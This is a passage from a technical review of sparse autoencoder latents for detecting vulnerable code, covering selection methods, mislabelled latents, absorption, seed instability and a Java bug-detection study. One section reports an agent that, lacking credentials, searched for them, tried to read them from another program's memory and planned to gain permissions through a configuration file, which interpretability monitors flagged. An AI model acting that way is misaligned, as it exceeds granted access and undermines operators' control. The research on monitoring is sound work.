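The researcher sees only the numbers, and the three largest differences are in latents for syntax. More pairs of the same kind would not help, as with mean-difference directions.

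Adding pairs with other weaknesses to the dataset helps only partly. Suppose SQL injection is the flaw in one pair in ten, the first five latents differ only on those pairs, and the general latent differs equally on every pair in the dataset. The general latent then ranks first with 0.9, while the plus sign latent still scores 0.4 and the SQL injection latent only 0.12. A mixed dataset therefore favours general latents. SQL pairs with many different flaws and fixes, including secure programs that join fixed strings harmlessly, would be better for finding the SQL injection latent.

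Ma and colleagues tested how often contrastive selection picks up surface patterns. They studied reasoning, not code, and selected the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from other text. They then inserted a few of each latent's most activating tokens, such as "wait", into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated 45% to 90% of the selected latents. A language model wrote counterexamples for the rest. By the paper's strict criteria, no latent reliably tracked reasoning. An equivalent test for security would put `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits, into a comment in a safe program. Lamsiyah and colleagues also argue that researchers have to vary the wording independently of the concept.

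Sparsity itself may favour such cues. In the simplified model that Ma and colleagues analyse, applied here to code, vulnerable code adds a fixed cue of strength 1 to the activation vector. It also adds a varied part, about 1 in length, that is spread at random over 100 directions, so each direction has a strength of about 0.1. With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.4, sparse coding reduces every strength by 0.2 and sets anything smaller than that to zero. The cue keeps a strength of 0.8, while the varied part keeps at most about 5% of its squared length. This assumes that the varied part has no direction in common across examples. If different vulnerabilities do share a direction, a latent could learn it.

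Contrastive selection can also miss a relevant latent. A latent for "this query handles untrusted input" might be equally active on both versions, because both handle untrusted input. Large dictionaries also make false positives likely. If a researcher tests 65,536 latents, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a false positive, about 65 will pass by chance, so the differences need checking on new pairs.

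### Having a language model describe each latent

In automatic description, which O'Neill and colleagues used to score latents, a language model describes each latent from text that activates it, then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate it. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) follows the standard SAEBench version, in which GPT-4o-mini sees the activating tokens marked, and random passages serve as the ones that don't activate the latent. Unlike contrastive selection, automatic description needs no labelled code.

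Descriptions of latents are often too literal. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) reports that a latent's strongest examples tend to be very similar, which biases the description towards their shared wording. If they all contain `strcpy`, the description will probably name that function, even if the latent also responds to other unchecked copies. The paper's pipeline therefore combines the five strongest examples with five random ones, and lists the output tokens that the latent's direction makes more or less likely.

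Other descriptions are too broad or wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples from its comparisons with existing descriptions. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, described one latent as responding to web development instructions, but text written from that description did not activate it, and the latent instead responded to the programming language Dart. Another latent, supposedly for third-person singular verbs, responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. A latent described as "SQL injection" needs to be tested in the same way, on newly written vulnerable queries.

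The standard score might not distinguish a latent that is active on vulnerable C code from one that is active on all C code. Random passages are mostly not code, so the description "vulnerable C code" could score well for either latent. Comparing vulnerable programs with their repaired versions would be a much harder test.

Weak activations are harder to describe. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) tested whether text examples that activate the same latent can be recognised as a group, and found accuracy up to 20% higher for the strongest tenth of activations than for the weakest. A subtle vulnerability might produce only weak activations. A low score is also hard to interpret because, as *DECODE* (2026) points out, latents have no known correct description, and the fault may lie in the dictionary rather than the description.

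### The latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) is probably still the most detailed public account of security latents in a large model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues studied Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in March 2024 and which is now several generations old. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream at its middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents.

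On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents were dead, so roughly 12 million were usable. In a random sample of latents from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer, so most were not just copies of neurons.

The researchers mostly searched for latents by entering text about a concept and reading the automatic descriptions of the most active ones. They often discarded latents that were also active on unrelated prompts. For unsafe code, they trained a linear classifier on latent activations for a small set of secure and vulnerable programs. The classifier could also have picked up surface differences between the programs, so the latent it identified needed support from other evidence.

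Templeton and colleagues first noticed a latent for code errors on a Python function that returned `left + rihgt`. It also responded to similar typos in C and Scheme, but not to "rihgt" in an English sentence. Other errors that activated it included division by zero, a request to repeat a message −1 times, array overflows, writes to null pointers and programs that exit with an error code. Some of the strongest examples contain a name that describes the problem, such as `thisFunctionCrashes`, but the latent doesn't depend on such names, since the misspelled variable and the division by zero activated it without one. Most of these errors are ordinary bugs, not security weaknesses.

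The unsafe code latent, from the smallest dictionary, is active on code with security vulnerabilities and on abstract discussions of them. It is also active on images of people bypassing security measures, although the SAE was trained only on text. The latent is therefore unlikely to represent only a few function names.

A latent in the largest dictionary activates on discussions of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a program. The images that activate it include hidden cameras, advertisements for keyloggers (tools that secretly record typing) and jewellery with a concealed USB drive.

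### Setting the latents high or low

To test whether the latents affect what the model writes, Templeton and colleagues *clamped* them, which means holding a latent at a chosen value c at every token:

a ← a + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ

This replaces the latent's contribution and leaves the rest of the activation vector unchanged, including the reconstruction error. Useful values were usually outside the latent's normal range. The model typically produced nonsense when the value was around 100 times the observed maximum.

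With the code-error latent set to three times its maximum activation, the model responded to a correct addition function with an invented error message. At minus five times the maximum, it gave the output that correct code would have produced, despite the misspelled variable. When the prompt ended with an extra `>>>`, Python's prompt for a new line of code, the model rewrote the function without the typo. The researchers say this last result depended on the details of the prompt.

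With the unsafe-code latent at five times its maximum, the model changed one line of a C program that copies "Hello, World!":

```c
// normal
char *dest = malloc(strlen(str1) + 1);

// with the latent set high
char *dest = malloc(strlen(str1));
```

The text has 13 characters, but C also stores a zero byte at the end. The second version reserves 13 bytes and then copies 14 into them, which is a buffer overflow. The model also left out the line that frees the memory. That omission is more careless than exploitable, so the latent may partly represent poor code in general. The paper shows only one program, gives no rates, and does not report what happens when the latent is set low, which a developer would want to know.

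When the backdoor latent was set high, the model wrote code that opened a network port and sent user input to it. The code had helpful comments and names like `socket_backdoor`. An attacker would be unlikely to label a backdoor this way, so the result fits a latent that represents the topic of backdoors at least as well as one that represents hiding them.

Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the existence of such latents, noting that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. Similarly, a model needs to represent buffer overflows to review code or explain a patch, so a latent for them does not show that the model will deliberately write one. They add that their work shows only that these latents could plausibly be useful for safety.

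Templeton and colleagues also compared latents with mean-difference directions built from one or two examples of each concept. In seven cases where steering with a latent worked, the mean-difference direction worked equally well in only two. Code errors were among the other five. However, one or two examples are too few for a fair comparison, since Wendlinger and colleagues needed about 50 pairs for a direction that closely matched the one from their full dataset. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods might do as well or better with more data.

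Strong activation is not a reliable sign that a latent affects the output. To estimate a latent's effect on the choice between two next tokens, Templeton and colleagues calculated its *attribution*:

attributionᵢ = fᵢ(dᵢ · g)

Here g is the gradient of the difference between the two tokens' scores, which measures how a small change in the activation vector would shift the choice. In a test on a question about a state capital, the ten latents with the largest effects when turned off included only three of the ten most active latents, but eight of the ten with the highest attribution. For SQL injection, one could calculate the attribution for a question mark against a quotation mark after `WHERE name = `. This might find latents that affect the choice even though their activity hardly differs between finished programs.

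### Security latents in newer models

Researchors have published little about individual security latents in newer models. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes the company's first use of tools from mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, in such an evaluation.

The most relevant later evidence is in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic trained an SAE about two thirds of the way through the model and used automatically generated contrastive pairs to find latents for a list of concepts, including unsafe behaviour and deception. It then flagged training transcripts on which these latents were unusually active. Anthropic had to remove flagged transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction, so distinguishing knowing about a behaviour from doing it was also a practical problem for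 monitoring.

In one episode, the model had to submit a digitally signed code change but lacked the credentials, so it searched the system for them and finally tried to extract them from another program's memory. A latent for security risks and data leaks became active when the model first inspected running processes. Another latent, for unsafe and risky code, peaked when the model suggested tools for reading the memory directly. In another episode, latents for backdoors, vulnerabilities and malware were active while the model planned to gain extra permissions by inserting code into a configuration file.

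Anthropic also steered the model with the unsafe-code latent in the credentials episode. Turning the latent either down or up made the model search for credentials less. With the latent turned down, the model completed the task by ordinary means, whereas with it turned up, the model more often refused to continue. In some other settings, a moderate increase made bad behaviour more common, while larger increases led mostly to refusals.

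This differs from the 2024 result, where setting a similar latent high produced a vulnerability, so turning up a latent called "unsafe code" does not reliably make a model's behaviour less safe. Anthropic suggests that such latents represent both the risky action and a negative judgement of it. Its evidence is that the ten emotion directions most similar to the unsafe-code latent were all negative, though the highest cosine was only 0.13. The tasks also differed, since Claude 3 Sonnet was writing a short program while Mythos Preview was acting as an agent that could stop and refuse.

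Anthropic ran these analyses on earlier versions of Mythos Preview, which may have behaved differently from the final version. The analyses also concern risky actions by an agent and do not show whether the latents distinguish vulnerable code from its repaired version, which is the more important question for code generation.

Some research on open models uses many latents together instead of studying individual ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (2025), for example, trains small classifiers on them. Newer tools may also reduce the need to describe latents one at a time. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for turning activations directly into text. In the Mythos Preview analysis, a related tool described the credentials episode as an attempt to extract secrets from memory, but Anthropic cautions that such tools can invent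 details.

### How finely a dictionary divides security

A dictionary could have one latent for vulnerabilities in general, one for each type of weakness, or one for each surface pattern, such as a function name. The published examples include both general and narrow latents. In Claude 3 Sonnet's smallest dictionary, the unsafe-code latent covers a broad concept, while another latent responds to the word "vulnerability" in discussions of security. A third responds to descriptions of phishing or spoofing attacks. Templeton and colleagues' published list of safety-related latents includes none for a classic weakness such as SQL injection or weak hashing, possibly because nobody searched for one.

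Larger dictionaries generally divide concepts more finely. In a comparison of three dictionaries, one latent for San Francisco in the smallest corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. A broad latent for unsafe code might split into latents for memory errors, injection and weak cryptography, or into latents for different programming languages. SAE training only rewards sparse, accurate reconstruction, so the resulting latents need not match CWE categories.

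Templeton and colleagues also measured how common a concept must be to get its own latent, using chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A dictionary with N live latents had about an even chance of including a concept that appeared slightly less often than once in N tokens. That frequency is roughly once in a million tokens for the smallest dictionary and once in 12 million for the largest. If the same rule applied to a public dictionary with 65,536 live latents, a concept would need to appear about once in 65,000 tokens. Many function names might be that common, but incorrect verification of a signed token probably is not.

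The rule comes from concepts with one-word names, so it may not hold for a vulnerability that looks different in every program. How faint a vulnerability's signal is may matter too. *SAGE* (2026), a vulnerability detection system, is based on the view that training for reconstruction tends to discard these signals because they are both faint and rare.

A model can know a concept even if the dictionary has no latent for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. A model can also represent a specific concept through a combination of general ones. SQL injection might have no latent of its own and appear instead as latents for "text from outside" and "database command" active together. Contrastive selection could easily miss this, because a secure query can activate both latents too.

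Latents can also capture what code does, beyond surface patterns. One latent in the smallest dictionary is active on the names of functions that add numbers, whatever they are called. It is also active when a function adds by calling another function, but not when the called function multiplies. When the researchers set this latent high, the model's output gave 3 as the result of a multiplication function called with 1 and 2. Detecting SQL injection also requires following behavior across function calls, because a program may pass user input through several functions before it reaches the database.

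Many latents for code are much more superficial. Those for Python syntax often also respond to Java, but not to less similar languages such as Haskell. The code-error latent was the only clear example that spans many languages. There may well be separate latents for unsafe queries in Python and in PHP, and a researcher who used only Python pairs would have no reason to notice the PHP one.

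## Whether a security feature stands for one concept

Sparse autoencoders promise latents that are monosemantic, meaning that each one stands for a single concept. Researchers mostly chose the security latents described so far on the basis of a few strong examples, which leaves open how those latents behave on other code. Calling a latent "SQL injection" implies three things that one can test:

- *Specificity*: the latent is active only on SQL injection.
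- *Sensitivity*: the latent is active on all SQL injection.
- *Causal effect*: changing the latent changes what the model does about SQL injection, in the way the label predicts.

### Testing an imagined "SQL injection" latent

Suppose a researcher runs 10,000 database functions through a model and its SAE. An attacker could exploit 100 of them through SQL injection. The latent responds as follows:

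| Latent | Vulnerable functions | Safe functions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly active | 45 | 5 |
| Weakly active | 35 | 315 |
| Inactive | 20 | 9,580 |

The two rates are

specificity = vulnerable functions with the latent active / all functions with the latent active

sensitivity = vulnerable functions with the latent active / all vulnerable functions

If any activation counts, specificity is 80/400, or 20%, and sensitivity is 80%. If only strong activations count, specificity rises to 90% and sensitivity falls to 45%. Statisticians call this kind of specificity "precision" and use "specificity" for the share of safe functions on which the latent stays inactive. That share is 97% even when weak activations count, but it makes the latent look more selective than it is because nearly all the functions are safe.

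For the causal test, the researcher clamps the latent at zero while the model writes code. Suppose the model normally writes a vulnerable query for 40 of 50 prompts, but does so for only 15 when the latent is clamped. The researcher also needs a control, such as clamping a different latent that contributes equally to the activation vector. If the model still writes 38 vulnerable queries under the control, the larger drop is probably specific to the first latent.

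Liu and Deng (2026) ran tests with such a control on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* They chose latents whose decoder directions favour a group of related output tokens, such as "trust" and "distrust". In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer, clamping the chosen latent at zero changed the score of its top token more than clamping the control did. This is a fairly easy test to pass, since the control has no particular connection to that token. SQL injection would be harder to test because it has no token of its own, and a quotation mark can be harmless in one query and dangerous in another.

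Clamping a latent at zero also changes nothing where it is already inactive, so a latent could pass the causal test and still fail to activate on most vulnerable code.

### Labels that fit only some activations

In the table, 45 of the 50 strongest activations are on vulnerable code. A researcher who looked only at these 50 would call the latent "SQL injection", although most of its activations are on safe functions.

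*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online commentary, argues that the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet has this problem. By Anthropic's own ratings, a typical activation of the latent has nothing to do with the bridge. The commentary estimates, from reading a graph by eye, that the label fits fewer than 10% of activations. An alarm based on the code-error latent would have the same trade-off as in the table, with many false alarms at a low threshold and many missed errors at a high one. One reader replied that weak activations matter less to the model's predictions than strong ones. That is a fair point about the latent's role in the model, but anyone building a detector still has to choose whether weak activations should trigger it.

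A latent's label can be wrong even when the latent activates strongly. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, studied public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, which have about 32,000 latents at each of the model's 32 layers. They first reproduced the kind of result Anthropic had reported. A latent in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When they amplified it, the model named coffee as its favourite drink instead of a margarita.

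Another latent, in layer 29, had the label "references to coffee" but responded to the token "coff", so it was also active on "coffin". When the researchers strongly suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead. This latent may well be monosemantic, but it stands for a piece of a word. Its position near the end of the model may explain this. Liu and Deng found that latents tied to particular output tokens become more common towards the end of Llama-3.1-8B and make up over half of the latents in the final layer.

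A latent labelled "SQL injection" could respond to the letters "inject". It would then activate on dependency injection, a harmless way of supplying a software component with the other components it needs.

Ronge and colleagues found other kinds of mismatch. A latent labelled as referring to climate change was active on 97% of tokens, so it would have almost perfect sensitivity for nearly any concept. A latent for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was active on "cup of poison" but not on the word "coffee" alone. Layer 18 had five latents with coffee in their labels, and the researchers chose ten words or phrases to fit each label. These words activated the intended latent more than the other four in only two of the five cases. These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how common such mismatches are.

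### Clear latents with poor sensitivity

The passages that activate a latent don't show which cases it misses. To find such cases, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 passages that activate a latent, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those activated the latent. The method needs no label for the latent, so a bad label cannot distort the result.

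In a test of a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million latents, most latents did well on new passages. But among 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages and 23 on at most a fifth. The quality of the passages does not explain these failures, because human raters judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of further real examples.

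The failure rate of about 6% covers only latents with at least 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens. This threshold probably excludes many latents for specific vulnerabilities. The new passages also resemble the old ones by design, so a latent that is active only on SQL injection in Python could get a perfect score and still miss every case in PHP.

Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew wider, across seven SAE designs. Splitting and absorption could both contribute.

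### Splitting and absorption

*Splitting* is the division of a latent into narrower ones in larger dictionaries, as happened with Claude 3 Sonnet's San Francisco latent. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a dictionary with one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". If an SQL injection latent split by programming language, each new latent could have excellent specificity, but none would cover the whole concept.

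Narrower latents can fit their cases more closely, so training may favour them even if the model doesn't make the same distinction. Shi and colleagues describe an extreme example from Makelov and colleagues, who used artificial data with only two true features. Over a wide range of penalty strengths, a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two latents. Separate latents for SQL injection in Python and PHP would therefore be weak evidence that the model has two separate concepts.

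A dictionary that is too small can have the opposite problem, *hedging*, where it merges concepts that often occur together. For example, one latent might represent both joining strings and SQL injection.

In *absorption*, a specific latent takes over part of a general latent's job. Suppose a model represents "unsafe code" along d₁ and "SQL injection" along d₂, two directions of length one at right angles. SQL injection is always unsafe, so both concepts are present whenever it occurs. If both have strength 1, the activation vector is

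a = d₁ + d₂

A dictionary with one latent per concept needs two active latents to rebuild this vector. The SAE can manage with one if it changes the direction of the SQL injection latent to (d₁ + d₂)/√2 and activates it at √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the L1 penalty is lower:

| | One latent per concept | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe code" latent on other unsafe code | 1 | 1 |
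| "Unsafe code" latent on SQL injection | 1 | 0 |
| "SQL injection" latent on SQL injection | 1 | 1.41 |
| L1 penalty on SQL injection | 2λ | 1.41λ |

The encoder can keep the general latent from activating on SQL injection by reading along d₁ − d₂, which gives 1 for other unsafe code and 0 for SQL injection. Someone looking at the general latent's strongest examples would see varied and convincing unsafe code, with nothing to suggest that SQL injection was missing. Superposition doesn't cause this, since d₁ and d₂ are orthogonal.

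Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a tiny SAE with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, it absorbed the general feature into the specific one.

For real models, the researchers chose a concept with known answers, the first letter of a word. In Gemma-2-2B, a latent for words starting with "S" had an F1 score of 0.81 but did not activate on "short". A latent for that specific word activated instead. When they removed the part of this latent's contribution that lay along a linear probe's direction for "S", it no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer about the first letter. The "short" latent was therefore carrying the first-letter information in place of the "S" latent.

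They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. According to Shi and colleagues, the average rate reached about 35% in some dictionaries and rose with width and sparsity. The measurement relies on hand-set thresholds and misses cases where several latents share the absorbed information. No dictionary's letter latents matched linear probes on this task. Letter latents tended to have high specificity and low sensitivity in dictionaries with few active latents per token, and the reverse in those with many.

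Even mild absorption leaves odd gaps in what a latent detects. *SAEBench* (2025) gives the example of a latent that is active on 95% of words starting with "S" but misses an arbitrary 5%. Low sensitivity can also have other causes. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that in very sparse ReLU dictionaries, the main latents for a letter were active on only 9% to 70% of words starting with that letter, and no other latent had absorbed the rest.

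All these measurements are of spelling, so the rates for security may differ. But the conditions for absorption are present in security too, because every specific weakness is also a case of unsafe code.

### Different random seeds, different latents

The latents an SAE learns depend partly on its random starting weights, which suggests that its dictionary is not simply a list of the model's concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared pairs of SAEs trained on the same activations, in the same order, with different seeds. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single latent in the other dictionary. The two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents in Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 latents each, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 each.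 Latents that appeared in only one dictionary were often easy to interpret, so any single run probably misses some meaningful ones.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) later found a pattern in this disagreement. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, they trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These unstable latents were active less often, and their descriptions more often concerned word fragments. Removing them hurt the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many. More training reduced the instability only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

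The unstable latents differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same subspace, a lower-dimensional part of the activation space. If several related concepts lie in one plane, two SAEs can represent that plane with different latents, just as one can describe a point's position by its distance north and east or by its distance northeast and northwest. The random starting weights may determine which latents each SAE learns.

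Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. Different runs almost always recovered the other 80 features, but a latent for one of the 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. This shows the mechanism is possible, but other causes may contribute in real models.

Specific vulnerabilities are rare, so their latents may be among the less stable. This is hard to check with public SAEs. Google DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed.

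Dictionaries of different sizes also contain different latents. The commentary on Claude 3 Sonnet compared 22 safety-related latents from the smallest dictionary with those listed for the largest and found counterparts for only seven. The latents for the word "vulnerability" and for phishing had none. This is weak evidence because, as another reader pointed out, Anthropic's published lists were incomplete.

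### Concepts left in the reconstruction error

A concept may be missing from the latents altogether and remain only in the reconstruction error, a − â. Shi and colleagues report a formula that Engels and colleagues fitted to dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 9B:

unexplained share of variance = 0.186 + 2.708 × N^(−0.317)

Here N is the number of latents. The formula gives about 27% for 65,536 latents and 22% for a million. Its value never falls below about 19%, but this limit is an extrapolation beyond the sizes tested.

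Some of the reconstruction error comes from shrinkage and other fitting problems, and some may be information that does not fit a sparse sum of directions. Engels and colleagues could predict much of the variation in the error's size from the activation vector itself, so the error is not just noise. They also found that larger dictionaries tended to reconstruct activations poorly in the same contexts as smaller ones. If a dictionary represents a certain kind of vulnerable code badly, a larger one may do so too.

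SAE latents can fail to fully separate information that a model has, as a chess experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, also described by Shi and colleagues, shows. The researchers trained SAEs on a transformer that predicts chess moves, so they knew the true position of every piece. On a measure of how well single latents match properties of the board, linear probes scored 0.98 and the best dictionary only 0.48. On a measure of how well the board can be reconstructed from several latents together, the best dictionary scored 0.85.

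One could train a linear probe on the reconstruction error a − â alone to distinguish vulnerable code from its repaired version. If the probe succeeded, the latents would be missing some security-relevant information.

### Comparisons with random models and dictionaries

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared Pythia models with copies that had random weights. They found similar interpretability scores for the two, mainly in the larger models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. When they gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's usual input vector, the scores fell to roughly the level of guessing. This fits the earlier suggestion that SAEs partly learn patterns in the text itself.

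The one difference was that latents in later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those from random copies mostly still responded to only one or a few. Comparing seeds also separates trained from random models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable latents fell sharply when they used a random copy of GPT-2. The chess dictionaries also outperformed SAEs for a random transformer, which scored only 0.11 on the measure for single latents and 0.01 on rebuilding the board.

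Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE instead of the model. They first used artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions and gave each SAE the correct number of latents. When some features were much more common than others, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones, which suggests that SAEs may miss features for rare vulnerabilities.

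They then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, leaving some of the SAEs' weights random. These SAEs did nearly as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on identifying a concept with a single latent (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, and checks that other facts about it stay the same.

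However, the most successful of these baselines is only partly random. Its decoder directions start at random but can move as long as they keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting direction. This still allows a cosine of up to 0.6 with a concept at right angles to the starting direction, so the SAE can learn a great deal. When the decoder directions were completely fixed, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, which suggests that causal tests can detect some real learning.

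The test with a single latent was less demanding. At one setting, the SAE with completely fixed directions scored 0.70, the same as the trained SAE. Since some latents in a large dictionary match a concept by chance, a researcher who selects the latent that best separates secure from insecure code should repeat the selection with a partly random dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as proof that SAEs fail.

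### Better dictionaries and larger units

One response to these problems is to improve the training. Matryoshka SAEs are meant to reduce absorption by training the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input without the rest, so that general latents there cannot rely on narrower latents outside it. Shi and colleagues report that widening the dictionary made absorption worse in every design that SAEBench compared except Matryoshka. But Matryoshka was one of the three designs that recovered less than a tenth of the features in the artificial data. Those features had no hierarchy, so the test may have understated Matryoshka's benefits.

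How much the latents depend on the random seed also varies with the SAE's design. In the GPT-2 experiments, SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents, but they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK at similar sparsity. JumpReLU was a reasonable compromise, with 3% unstable latents and 88% of the variance explained. Gerasimov and colleagues built a more stable dictionary by pooling latents from several runs, keeping those most likely to reappear, and training briefly again. This method hardly reduced the variance explained, but it might discard latents for rare vulnerabilities.

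Another response is to use groups of latents instead of single ones, which works well for splitting. If separate latents for Python, PHP and Java detect 50, 30 and 15 of 100 vulnerable functions, with no overlap, the group detects 95, although it also raises all of their false alarms. Finding the whole group can be difficult. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Bhalla and colleagues in which related latents sometimes had dissimilar directions, but the researchers could group them by how often they were active together.

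Groups may also be more reproducible. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) predicts that agreement on a whole subspace should depend less on the starting weights than agreement on single directions within it, a prediction that fits the GPT-2 results. But a subspace shared by several string-handling concepts would not by itself show which of them is present.

A third reply is that a dictionary can be useful without being the only correct one. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating it as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activation space. If a latent leads a reviewer to a real vulnerability, it doesn't matter whether another training run would have produced the same latent. This argument is convincing when researchers use latents to search for problems, but much weaker when they want to rule problems out, because an inactive latent is evidence of safety only if its sensitivity is high.

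### Which failures matter most for security

Missing a vulnerability usually costs more than investigating a false alarm. Suppose it costs 100 times as much. In the imagined test, counting only strong activations misses 55 vulnerable functions and raises 5 false alarms, which together cost as much as 5,505 false alarms. Counting every activation misses 20 and raises 320 false alarms, which together cost as much as 2,320. Counting every activation is therefore better, despite its specificity of only 20%, provided that reviewers keep taking the alarms seriously.

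Weak activations and overly broad latents are therefore relatively tolerable. As with the one-step encoder, a completely inactive latent is worse. Absorption is particularly dangerous for a general "unsafe code" alarm, which could miss a common weakness because that weakness has its own latent. Monitoring the specific latents as well would help, if researchers know which ones they are. A concept that exists only in the reconstruction error has no latent to monitor, so detecting it requires another method, such as a linear probe on the full activation vector.

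Seed dependence makes results harder to reproduce, but it could help a detector. If two dictionaries each missed 20% of vulnerable functions independently, a detector using both would miss only 4%. The real gain would probably be smaller, since some vulnerable code may be hard for any dictionary to represent.

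## Detecting vulnerable code from sparse features

A detector of vulnerable code can combine many latents, so it may work even if no single latent represents one concept. Its most important baseline is a classifier that uses the model's activation vectors directly. If that classifier does equally well, the latents don't improve detection, although they might still help a reviewer understand why the detector flagged a function.

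### A classifier for buggy Java functions

The 2025 study *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* used existing dictionaries for two small models, GPT-2 Small (24,576 latents per layer) and Gemma 2B (16,384). The researchers ran buggy and patched versions of Java functions through the model and the SAE, and scored each latent i on the training pairs:

Δᵢ = mean over pairs of |fᵢ on the buggy version − fᵢ on the patched version|

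They passed the highest-scoring latents to a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree classifies a function by comparing individual latents with a series of thresholds. Neither the model nor the SAE needed further training.

| Dataset | Where the bugs come from | Single-function bugs | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitBug-Java | 2023 commits in 55 open-source projects | 90 | 0.89 (Gemma 2B) |
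| Defects4J | 17 open-source projects | 488 | 0.76 (GPT-2 Small) |
| HumanEval | errors inserted into solutions to programming exercises | 162 | 0.67 (Gemma 2B) |

The forests based on Gemma 2B beat every baseline on all three datasets. The baselines were word-count classifiers and three smaller transformers fine-tuned on the same functions.

Because the formula averages absolute differences, a latent that rises by 3 in half of the pairs and falls by 3 in the other half scores 3, the same as a latent that always rises by 3. But the first latent's activation doesn't indicate which version is buggy. Contrastive selection, described earlier, averages activations before comparing them, so it would give this latent a score of 0.

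### A best score from about 36 functions

The researchers kept a fifth of each dataset for testing. For GitBug-Java that is 18 pairs, or about 36 functions, so the score of 0.89 corresponds to roughly four mistakes. With so few functions, the true accuracy could plausibly be between 75% and 96%.

The researchers also tried every layer and several numbers of latents, and they describe no separate data for choosing among these settings. Picking the best of many results overstates accuracy. If the true accuracy were 75% at each of Gemma 2B's 26 layers and the results were independent, the best result would average about 88%. Neighbouring layers tend to give similar results, so the real effect is probably smaller. The small dataset also puts the fine-tuned transformers at a disadvantage, since they had only about 72 pairs to learn from.

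The F1 score on HumanEval is no higher than that of a classifier that labels every function buggy. Half of the functions are buggy, so such a classifier has a precision of 0.5 (the share of flagged functions that are buggy), a recall of 1 (the share of buggy functions that it flags), and an F1 score of 0.67.

The paper's datasets contain bugs in general, although it presents its subject as vulnerability detection. In its main example, a function builds a database address and adds a slash even when no database name follows. The resulting malformed address is not in itself a security hole. The study is therefore evidence about detecting bugs, and only indirectly about detecting vulnerabilities.

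The researchers also examined which latents the forests relied on in layer 0, the model's first layer. They take the result as evidence that Gemma 2B represents the meaning of code early on. But at this point the activation vector has been through at most one round of attention, so a latent can reflect the current token and something about earlier tokens, but hardly the path of a value through several steps of a function. A patch often adds a check such as `if (x != null)`, so latents for `if` and `null` would help the forests recognise patched code without representing any bug. The word-count classifiers could use the same cue but did worse, so probably either the latents contain more information than word counts or selecting them on pairs helped.

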